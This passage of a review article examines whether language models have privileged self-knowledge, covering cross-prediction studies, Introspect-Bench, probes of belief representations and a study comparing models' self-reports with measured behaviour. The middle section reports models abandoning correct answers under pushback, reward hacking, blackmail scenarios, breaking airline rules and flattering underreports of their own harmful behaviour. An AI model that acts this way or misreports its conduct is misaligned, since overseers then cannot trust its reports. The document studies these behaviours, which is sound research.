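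These numbers are invented, but the researchers found the same pattern on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. On average, the correlation was 0.03 lower for unrelated models than for the model itself, and no other group differed significantly. They also estimated that a difference of 1.0 in similarity goes with a difference of 0.10 in this correlation. By that estimate, C should be 0.08 below A, but it is only 0.03 below. So the models matched their own probabilities slightly less well than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text, gave much the same result.

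This result doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues, because their models mostly showed the advantage only after training, and Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train theirs. The questions were also about English, not about the model. A model with perfect access to its own sentence probabilities might reasonably ignore them when judging grammar, since a grammatical sentence can be very improbable. The experiment shows that models don't use this information unprompted, but they might be able to if asked for it.

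It does expose a gap in the earlier experiment, which didn't include nearly identical models and so gives only a hint of how much similarity matters. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 36.2 per cent when predicting GPT-4, another OpenAI model, and at 35.2 per cent when predicting Llama. If similarity accounted for most of the accuracy, we might expect GPT-4o to do noticeably better on GPT-4. But Binder and colleagues didn't measure how similar these models were, and GPT-4 may have been harder to predict for other reasons.

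### Later comparisons

Researchers have since applied cross-prediction to behaviour that people have more reason to ask about. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B became much better after training at judging claims about how their responses would change if the prompt were different, but each learned to judge such claims about the other just as well. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Llama and Qwen models explained their own and each other's behaviour, and neither was consistently better at explaining its own. The explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

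*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite. One model explained its answer to a question, and a second model used the explanation to predict how the first would answer related questions. The predictions were better when the first model had written the explanation itself than when a model from another family had written it, even a stronger one. Some of the models could have been reporting what was in their reasoning traces, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't write any.

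The rival explanations all came from other families, though, so this result has the weakness that Song, Mahowald and Hu identified. A near twin of Gemma might explain Gemma's answers equally well. The negative results have limits too. The two models in *Would this change your answer?* are small, and in Binder and colleagues' experiment the weakest model had almost no advantage. Neither group of results settles what a large model could learn about itself. (A further comparison, in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), replaces the second model with the same question about AI agents in general.)

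### Guessing the sampling temperature

Cross-prediction can also test a model's reports about one of its settings, instead of its future answers. Comșa and Shanahan's example of minimal introspection was a model that inferred its own sampling temperature. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge the temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered HIGH. They offered these cases to clarify the concept of introspection, and said the model's judgement wasn't always right.

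Song, Mahowald, Hu and Lederman tested whether two GPT and two Gemini models could report their own temperature, which was set between 0 and 2. The prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models almost always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence. They apparently judged by how strange the sentence sounded, without allowing for the prompt having asked for a strange one.

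The researchers then gave each sentence, with a description of the request behind it, to all four models. The model that had written a sentence judged the temperature used to generate it no better than the others did, and none of them did better than chance. A model with some internal sign of its temperature should at least have beaten chance.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the writers, because they gave their verdicts at the temperature they were judging, which could be very high, while the outside judges always ran at 0. Still, a model is unlikely to be able to introspect on its temperature. The setting takes effect only after the network has scored the possible next tokens, so the network cannot detect it within a single forward pass. It can infer the setting only from the resulting text, which outside judges can also read. A model could therefore fail this test and still have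 privileged access to something that happens inside the network, such as the answer it is about to give.

### Introspect-Bench

The strongest recent claim of a self-advantage comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. The π in the title stands for a model's policy, where π(a | s) is the probability that the model produces the token a after the text s. If f is some property of that policy, a model introspects on f when it can accurately compute

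f(π(a | s), s)

directly, without writing out any reasoning. For example, f could be the second word of the model's response to s. This definition doesn't require that outsiders be unable to compute the same thing, so any evidence of privileged access has to come from comparing models.

Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- **Predicting a word.** The model says which word will come first, second or later in its response to a prompt.
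- **Predicting a decision.** The model reads an ethical dilemma with two options, and estimates how likely it would be to choose each one after reasoning step by step.
- **Recognising a prompt.** The model reads one of its own responses and picks the prompt that produced it from several paraphrases.
- **Decoding clues.** The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

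Naphade and colleagues report scores for ten models, including these five:

| Model | Word | Decision | Prompt | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0% | 58.6% | 60.7% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 70.3% | 42.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 63.0% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.6% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 97.6% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2% | 54.1% | 36.3% | 94.5% |

The scores alone are little evidence of introspection, because anyone good at guessing games could decode most of the clues. The paper's example of the prompt task has three options, so guessing would score 33 per cent, and Hermes may hardly have done better than that. The score table also doesn't include a player that always predicts the most common first or second word, the baseline Binder and colleagues used.

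On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models for this comparison, so if the result holds, the advantage doesn't depend on special training.

However, this comparison is less strict than Binder and colleagues'. The outside models weren't fine-tuned, so they had no examples of the target's behavior to learn from. Naphade and colleagues also chose tasks on which models' responses differ widely, which makes it harder for one model to predict another. And they didn't control for similarity. Without fine-tuning, a Gemini model that simply predicted its own next word would be right about itself more often than about Llama, because it resembles itself more. They tested three Gemini Flash models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, among others, so they could have checked whether closely related models predicted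 each other almost as well as themselves.

### Predicting a decision before reasoning

The dilemma task deserves separate attention because a model could hardly carry out pages of reasoning within a single forward pass. Naphade and colleagues compared three sets of probabilities: the model's choices after reasoning (p), its prediction of those choices (p′), and its immediate answer to the dilemma (p*). They measured the distance between two sets by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

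KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is 0 when the two are identical. In GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer than the immediate answers to what the model chose after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden access to its long-term behaviour.

A simpler explanation is that the model becomes more cautious when it has to predict the result of careful thought. Suppose it would choose option A with probability 0.7 after reasoning, but its immediate answer gives A 0.95. The distance is

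0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 0.32.

If the model predicts a 50–50 choice, which it could do without knowing anything about itself, the distance is only about 0.08. Naphade and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which three other models strongly disagreed, so hedging could often be sensible. To rule out hedging as the explanation, they could ask the model to predict what a different AI system would choose after careful reasoning. If those predictions came just as close to the model's own eventual choices, the result wouldn't depend on self-knowledge.

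The mechanism Naphade and colleagues propose doesn't rule out hedging either. They found that Qwen3-32B's prediction and its immediate answer diverged around layer 60. There the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token, was spread more widely when it was making a prediction. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two. They call the mechanism attention diffusion, and suggest that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

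That would be a way of thinking more carefully about the dilemma, which the model could do without examining itself. Most of the difference remains unexplained. The prompt for predictions was longer than the prompt for immediate answers, and the extra text alone might spread the attention. A better comparison would use an equally long prompt that asked for a careful answer but not for a prediction.

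They also tested how a model might acquire self-prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with words chosen at random from a list of 50. Afterwards, the model could often say what its first or second word would be, although they had not trained it to make such predictions. This shows that ordinary training can produce self-prediction as a by-product. But the model may have only learned to associate each question with a word, and to give that word whether asked to answer the question or to predict its answer.

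### Self-simulation and self-monitoring

Binder and colleagues suspect that their models predict themselves by self-simulation, which means computing what they would output and then using the result to answer. On this hypothesis, a model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" would first compute "Fuji" in its middle layers, as if it were completing the sentence, and then extract the "u" in later layers.

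Self-simulation would explain most of Binder and colleagues' results. The internal run would include the model's less likely answers, so the model could estimate their frequencies well. Fine-tuning that changed the model's real answer would also change the simulated one. A film review, or an exchange in which the user asks "Are you sure?", would be too long to simulate in one pass. Naphade and colleagues say that they prevented self-simulation by forbidding written reasoning, but the model could still simulate itself silently. However, Binder and colleagues had only behavioural evidence, and left it to others to look for the two stages inside an open model.

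The argument about similarity is also partly compatible with self-simulation. A nearly identical model that simulated the first would predict it almost as well as the first predicts itself, while a dissimilar model would not. Whether the first model's access to itself counts as privileged therefore depends on whether we accept the nearly identical model as an observer.

Self-monitoring, in Singh and colleagues' sense, would require one internal state to represent something about another. In the Mount Fuji example, the later layers only have to take the second letter of a word, as they would if the word had been in the prompt. No part of the network has to represent "Fuji" as the model's own likely answer, or as a guess. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the dispute similarly, concluding that models model themselves better than they model others,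 because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show any explicit awareness of how they process information.

### Which account of self-knowledge fits

The short-answer results fit the simulation account best. Binder and colleagues' models could tell what they would do in an imagined situation, an ability that Goldman's account says is needed to simulate others. If the account is right, Llama's wrong predictions about GPT-4o should tend to match what Llama would have said. Accuracy figures alone can't show this, but the researchers could check by comparing each wrong prediction with Llama's own answer.

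Transparency can explain some of the same results, such as correct predictions about science questions. It is also compatible with the grammar experiment, since a model that judges the sentence and reports the result does not need to use its own probabilities. But no fact about the world determines which animal should follow "sheep, lion, cow", so the model has to generate an answer to predict what it would say.

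The inferential account fits the temperature results well, because the models interpreted their own sentences as any reader would, with the same mistakes. It also fits the "Are you sure?" result and the later experiments in which an outside model learned just as much from the same examples. It fits the calibration result less well, because the training data didn't include the frequencies that M1 predicted. Defending the account would require showing that a nearly identical model, trained on the same data, could also predict those frequencies, and even then that model might be doing so by simulation.

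None of these results requires a separate monitor to explain it. The dilemma result would come closest if it survived a control for hedging, because a state that tracked the model's leanings might let the model anticipate its decision without simulating all the reasoning. But the model could make the same forecast from a good general theory of how AI systems resolve dilemmas.

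## Whether a model's account of its behaviour is about itself

A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour may be using information about itself, or only information about how AI assistants usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separate these possibilities by asking a model how often it would do something, and then how often "capable AI agents in general" would do it. If the model has information about itself in particular, its first answer should predict its behaviour better than its second.

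This comparison covered nine evaluations, most of them about undesirable behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer, or using blackmail. The twelve model entries came from six laboratories. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

### Conditions, rates and predictions

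The sycophancy evaluation uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions in each subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is right. Each subject is a condition, and the model's measured rate for a condition is the share of its correct answers that it abandons. If it gets 16 chemistry questions right and abandons 4 of those answers, its rate for chemistry is 25 per cent.

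A prediction is an estimate of that rate. In direct self-report, the simplest of the fifteen prediction methods, the prompt describes the situation and asks the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. Other methods give the predictor more information, ask about someone else, or don't consult the model at all.

Blandfort and Pawar score each method by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A method does well if it picks out the subjects on which the model gives in most, even if all its estimates are too low. A method that gives the same estimate for every subject scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this when asked directly, answering 0 per cent each time. When it saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in, which anyone could calculate without querying Llama,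 correlated with Llama's behaviour at +0.37.

To avoid choosing methods that happened to suit the test, the researchers adjusted the settings on one part of the conditions (for sycophancy, 34 subjects), then kept those settings fixed and scored the methods once on the rest. They also wrote down their main claims beforehand. Of the thirteen outcomes, nine came out as specified, one partially did, and three failed.

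### Changing the subject of the question

These are the average correlations with a model's measured behaviour over all the evaluations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's direct self-report | +0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, having seen the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, having seen the same items | +0.28 |
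| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, having seen the same items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Seeing the items helped a great deal, but asking about the model itself worked only about as well as asking the generic question. The small difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance.

The +0.35 makes the models' self-knowledge look worse than it was. Averaging many predictions cancels some of their individual errors, so an average often beats a single predictor of equal skill. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. These had a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with another model's, an advantage of only 0.02. The +0.53 mainly indicates how alike the models are. Self-prediction doesn't have to match it, because it uses measurements of the conditions in question.

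A model asked about AI agents in general might imagine itself in the situation and report what it would do. The generic question would then draw on self-knowledge too, so equal scores would not show whether the model's account is about itself. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions for the smaller models so that the word "you" did not appear before the final question. The scores were still almost the same, +0.37 for the question about the model and +0.38 for the generic one. The change removes an obvious cue for a model to think of itself, but a model could still use itself as its example.

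The comparison between models is a better answer to the objection, because predictions based on self-simulation should fit the model that made them more closely than others. The development data showed a slight sign of this. When the smaller models predicted each other's scores on knowledge questions, their predictions about a named model matched their own results (+0.28) better than that model's (+0.21). Working through the items apparently influenced their answers whichever model the question named. But the models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves on this evaluation mostly disappeared in the final test.

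### How much there was to know

A model can't demonstrate special knowledge of itself on a behaviour that all models share. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model:

1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given chance variation in the measurements. It is below 1 because a model that gives up four chemistry answers in one run might give up six in the next.

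Suppose c is 0.9. If r_pool is 0.54, the ratio of r_pool to c is 0.6. The other models then account for 0.36 of the reliable variation, the square of that ratio, and the model-specific share is the remaining 0.64. If r_pool is 0.88, the model-specific share is only about 0.04.

The second case resembles the knowledge questions, where the real estimate was also about 0.04 because models largely find the same subjects hard. A model with perfect self-knowledge would make almost the same predictions as one that only knew which subjects are hard, so finding no advantage for the self is weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge. For reward hacking, where a model can earn more points by choosing an answer it believes is wrong, the share was about 0.10.

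The evaluations with large shares provide a better test. On demographic bias, with a share of 0.76, the questions about the model and about AI agents in general did equally well (+0.26). The share was largest, about 0.97, for breaking the airline's rules, and there the question about the model did better than the one about AI agents in general (+0.11 compared with −0.09). It also did better at predicting when the model would pass the customer to a human agent (+0.22 compared with +0.02).

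These two airline results each rest on only seven conditions per model, and other models' averaged answers did about as well as the model's own. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they had to predict both how a long exchange would go and how they tend to behave. The evidence against self-knowledge is therefore weakest in the airline setting, where a model had the most to know about itself.

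The formula gives only an upper limit on what a model could report, since the model might not have access to a stable peculiarity of its own behaviour. The estimate also depends on which other models are in the pool. After allowing for the average behaviour of those models, Blandfort and Pawar found that predictions made with the exact items had a partial correlation of +0.12 with the model's own behaviour. This correlation could come from a little self-knowledge or from good judgements about the items that the average missed.

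### Reading one's own record

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does when both see its history, since the record might prompt the model to recognise its own habits. They showed each model its measured rates on some conditions and asked it to predict its rates on the others. The models' predictions had a correlation of +0.19 with their behaviour, compared with +0.28 for an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, given the same history.

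The analyst may have been a better forecaster than some of the models, so in a further experiment each of the six smaller models read its own history and those of the other five. The correlation was +0.24 for a model's own history and +0.25 for another's, which means a model's skill as a reader can't explain why it had no advantage on its own history.

### Flattering answers

Naming the model did affect the level of its estimates. For harmful behaviour, direct self-reports were 15 percentage points lower than the same model's answers about AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when the model saw the exact items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate reflects well on the model, self-reports were higher, by 7 points without the items and 2 with them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so they treat it as descriptive.

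Asking a model about AI agents in general, instead of about itself, reduces its tendency to underestimate but does not bring the typical estimate closer to the truth. Over all the evaluations, the average size of the error was 25 points for direct self-reports and 27 for the corresponding generic answers. For reward hacking, direct self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic answers were 31 points too high.

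Part of the difference comes from how the models interpret the question. When asked what they would do, they often state a policy ("I would not") and answer 0. When asked about a typical assistant, they estimate a frequency and consider, for instance, how a confident user might sway it. With the exact items, the smaller models answered 0 for themselves and more than 0 for the generic agent in 27 per cent of pairs, and the reverse in 3 per cent.

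Describing the bad behaviour more explicitly made some models deny it more firmly. One Gemini model predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75 per cent, but predicted 0 per cent when the prompt described the behaviour as choosing the wrong answer for points.

The models may have deliberately misreported their behaviour. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from opinion surveys in which a respondent reports only how many behaviours on a list apply, not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour should reveal its rate, but the estimates did not correlate with what the models did. This makes deliberate misreporting less likely, though they acknowledge that their methods can't fully distinguish it from ignorance.

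### Whether stronger models know themselves better

The frontier models' direct self-reports were only 0.02 better than those of the smaller models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Across all twelve entries, models that knew more about the test subjects tended to give better self-reports (+0.48), but with so few entries this could be chance.

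The comparison covers only four evaluations because, in the others, several frontier models behaved almost identically in every condition. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail scenarios, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. They might have recognised the scenarios as tests, but the experiment could not detect this. All the evaluations were public, and the models that reasoned did so only at a low setting.

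### Training a model on its own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models to predict their own answers to yes-or-no questions about their traits. They focused on the acquiescence gap, a tendency that varies between models. If a model claims a trait 70 per cent of the time when claiming it means answering "yes", but 50 per cent when it means answering "no", its gap is 20 points.

The models learned to predict their gaps well, but the training also changed the gaps. The table compares each trained model's predictions with its behaviour before and after:

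| Model | Average change in the gap | Correlation with old behaviour | Correlation with new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, so anyone who checked them only against the training data would overestimate its self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar write that the predictions of Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly reflected its old behaviour. Their figures suggest the opposite, since Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour much better. Its answers and predictions may have changed together.

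The benefits were narrow. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama to predict properties of its reply to a single prompt, as Binder and colleagues had done. Its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its direct self-reports and its behaviour barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two abilities draw on different information. The model computes its next reply in the forward pass that produces it, so training only has to teach it to report something already in its activations. But no single pass has to represent how often the model gives in over hundreds of conversations. They present this as a hypothesis and did not examine the models' activations.

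### Behaviours trained into a model

In other experiments, models have reported specific, unusual facts about themselves. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models trained to make risky choices described their attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example, a model trained on insecure code that can state "The code I write is insecure". A model relying on a general theory of AI assistants would be unlikely to give that answer, which is also unflattering.

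In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran these experiments on open models with questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models' answers matched their training every time for risky choices, at least 82 per cent of the time for insecure code, and 56 to 72 per cent of the time for a game in which the model tries to make a user say a secret word.

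A small change inside a model is enough to produce such reports. Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same results without fine-tuning by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither had much effect on reports about the other behaviour. So the fine-tuning probably did not activate a general ability to observe oneself.

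A vector that pushes a model towards risk might also make it answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without the model inspecting its choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the risk result as requiring privileged access. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Self-Interpretability*, allowing that the training may merely have taught the models to describe themselves as risk-seeking as well as to take risks.

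The generic-agent control would be useful here too. If a model trained on insecure code also said that AI agents in general write insecure code, the training would have changed its view of AI agents, not only of itself. The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues print are all about the model itself.

Training a model to behave in a certain way does not reliably enable it to report that behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls this form of self-awareness unreliable in models that have not been trained to report on themselves. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with a set of constraints from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for stating them when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

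### Randomly assigned preferences

Plunkett and colleagues asked for more detail than a single word. They invented 100 characters who each choose between two things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five features, such as size and ceiling height. Each feature has a random weight wᵢ between −100 and +100, and the character picks the option with the higher total,

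Σ wᵢxᵢ, for i = 1 to 5,

where xᵢ is the option's value for that feature on a common scale. Suppose the weights are +80 for natural light and −50 for size, and the other features are equal. A bright, large condo with values of 0.6 and 0.9 gets 48 − 45 = 3, while a dark, small one with values of 0.3 and 0.1 gets 24 − 5 = 19. Macbeth takes the second, which few people would guess.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices by characters who each weighted the features of their options. The models saw 50 choices by each character but not the weights. The researchers then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine being each character and report how heavily they weighted each feature. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The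 original models' reports correlated with those learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense.

Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences that nobody had assigned, such as those they followed when choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean. For these preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But such preferences probably come largely from common sense, and Plunkett and colleagues don't report whether another model could have predicted them equally well.

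The main result doesn't establish privileged access either. The training choices reveal the weights, so a second model trained on the same choices might report the weights just as accurately. The models could also have learned the preferences as facts about Macbeth rather than about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Singh and colleagues think the controls against guessing from the prompt are strong, but point out that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring during the decision.

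Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn such preferences well before it can report them. Early in training, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained on reports. In the main comparison of sizes, smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose equally well without learning to report accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of their preferences.

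The difference seems to depend partly on where the network stores a preference. In Qwen3-32B, information about the preference moved five or six layers earlier as the reports improved. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, reported its preferences much better when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all of them. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that put it into words.

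They also compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported them. The parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in the more accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the less accurate ones. This is evidence that accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. A shared cause would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection, but not a definition that requires an advantage over an observer with the same training examples.

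### A general theory applied to oneself

These positive results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's because the models were asked about different things. The questions to Betley's and Plunkett's models were about particular preferences the models had just learned from many consistent examples. Nobody had trained Llama to give in more often on philosophy than on chemistry. That difference could result from many small influences, without the network storing it anywhere as a fact it could report.

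The scoring also rewards different kinds of knowledge. A model trained to take risks succeeds by saying that it likes risk. An equally accurate answer, repeated in every condition of Blandfort and Pawar's test, would score zero because the test mainly measures whether a model knows when its behaviour varies. Still, their results don't suggest that models know the overall level of their behaviour well. In the development data for an evaluation of misuse under pressure, a model's self-reports and the average of other models' self-reports were both 32 points too low.

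When models describe ordinary tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into them, the best explanation is that they are drawing on a general theory of AI assistants. It accounts for why their answers agree with each other, describe other models almost as well, and are no less accurate when the question isn't about the model answering. This is theory of mind applied to oneself, as the inferential account describes, but without the extra evidence that Carruthers thinks people get from inner speech. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that models' self-reported traits were inconsistently related to their behaviour, and that the relationship was negative for several traits.

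Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned this theory from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their usual training rewarded them for tracking their own tendencies. They did not test where the theory came from. One test would be to fine-tune a model on documents that falsely describe how most AI assistants respond to pushback. If its self-reports changed to match the documents while its behaviour stayed the same, the theory would be the likely source of the reports.

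## How models represent their own and others' beliefs internally

According to the inferential account, a model judges its own beliefs by applying its theory of mind to itself. If so, it should use the same mechanism for its own beliefs and for others'. Behaviour alone can't show whether it does. In Ackerman's game, several models noticed a teammate's ignorance but not their own, which could mean that they have separate mechanisms or that they have a single one and often fail to apply it to themselves. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the mechanism directly.

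Researchers look for different things depending on what they mean by "self". Some study the model's view of the facts, as opposed to a character's. Others study its position as a participant in a conversation, or its claims to have a mind. Evidence about one may not be evidence about the others.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a statement is true. They give it many statements whose truth they know, record a list of activations x from one place in the network each time, and search for a list of weights w and a number b such that

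p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The product w·x is a weighted sum. If the activations are 1.2 and 0.4, the weights 2 and −1, and b is −0.5, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. The researchers then test the probe on new statements. The network itself doesn't change.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of a network's activations, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation. But the model may not use the information that the probe finds, just as a computer's programs don't use the fan noise that reveals how hard the processor is working.

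### The reader's view and the character's

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what was in the pitcher:

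| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | Oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained separate probes for the last two columns on each of the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate.

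These heads must contain more than the facts of the story, because a probe that detected only what was true would be right about Noor's beliefs half the time. Seeing the swap makes Noor more likely to believe one statement and less likely to believe the other, so a linear probe couldn't succeed by adding a signal for whether she saw it to a signal for which milk the statement mentions. The network must already have combined these two pieces of information.

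The "self" in the paper's title is the reader who knows everything in the story. Zhu and colleagues treat this reader's view as the model's own belief, but they labelled it by what was true in the story, not by what the model answered. Their probe therefore can't distinguish the model's belief from the facts. Doing so would require cases where the model misunderstood the story. Zhu and colleagues also warn against taking their results as evidence of self-awareness.

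To find out whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues altered the activations of the most informative heads while it answered questions about similar stories. They pushed them in a direction that marked a statement as true for the character but false for the reader. They did the same with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, and these are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and alteration | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions of a story right |
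|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unaltered | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unaltered | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The direction influenced the answers, and Mistral became much better at the task. DeepSeek gained 27 points on false beliefs but lost 10 on true ones, and it got both versions of a story right about as often as before. It seems to have become more likely to attribute false beliefs without getting better at distinguishing them from true ones.

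The same direction also raised Mistral's score on predicting what a character with a false belief would do, from 30 to 40 per cent, and on inferring a false belief from an action, from 22 to 38 per cent. Both models were weak even for their time, though. GPT-4 already got both versions of the belief questions right for 97 per cent of the stories.

### Information that a probe finds but the model may not use

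Researchers have since decoded characters' beliefs from other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that also processes video, encode what a character in a simple grid world believes. But van Duijn and colleagues report that a model's representation of someone else's belief shifts even with prompt changes that shouldn't matter, while its representation of the reader's view stays fairly stable.

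In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) show how a probe can mislead researchers about what information a model uses. They gave open models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the activations at the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. This result doesn't establish that the model uses that information to keep the two apart.

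To test this, they copied small parts of those activations from one text to another to find which part controlled the model's answers. A part that changed the answer about Anna's belief changed the answer about reality 87 to 95 per cent as effectively. It therefore encoded the colour but not whether it was the one Anna believed or the real one, and the distinction the probe had found did not control the answer at that point.

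When the model later reached the question, it used one small set of directions to select Anna's colour and another to select the real one. Removing the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 95.6 per cent to zero, and removing the reality directions had a similar effect on questions about reality. Removing random directions made almost no difference. So these models store both colours in the same way but use largely separate directions to retrieve them.

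Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, finds a character's belief. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains:

1. As it reads, the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
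2. It stores the markers for Carla and the cup alongside "coffee".
3. When it reaches the question, it uses those markers to look up which drink goes with them, and finds that it is the second.
4. It uses that result to fetch the word "coffee".

To test this, they took activations from the end of another prompt, where the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink in the story. When they copied these into layers 34 to 52, the model changed its answer from "coffee" to "beer", which was the answer to neither prompt. In those layers, the activations apparently carried only the instruction to fetch the first drink, which was beer in the original story. When they copied the activations in after layer 56, the answer became "tea". This is better evidence than a probe could provide, because the researchers predicted a surprising change in behaviour and then produced it.

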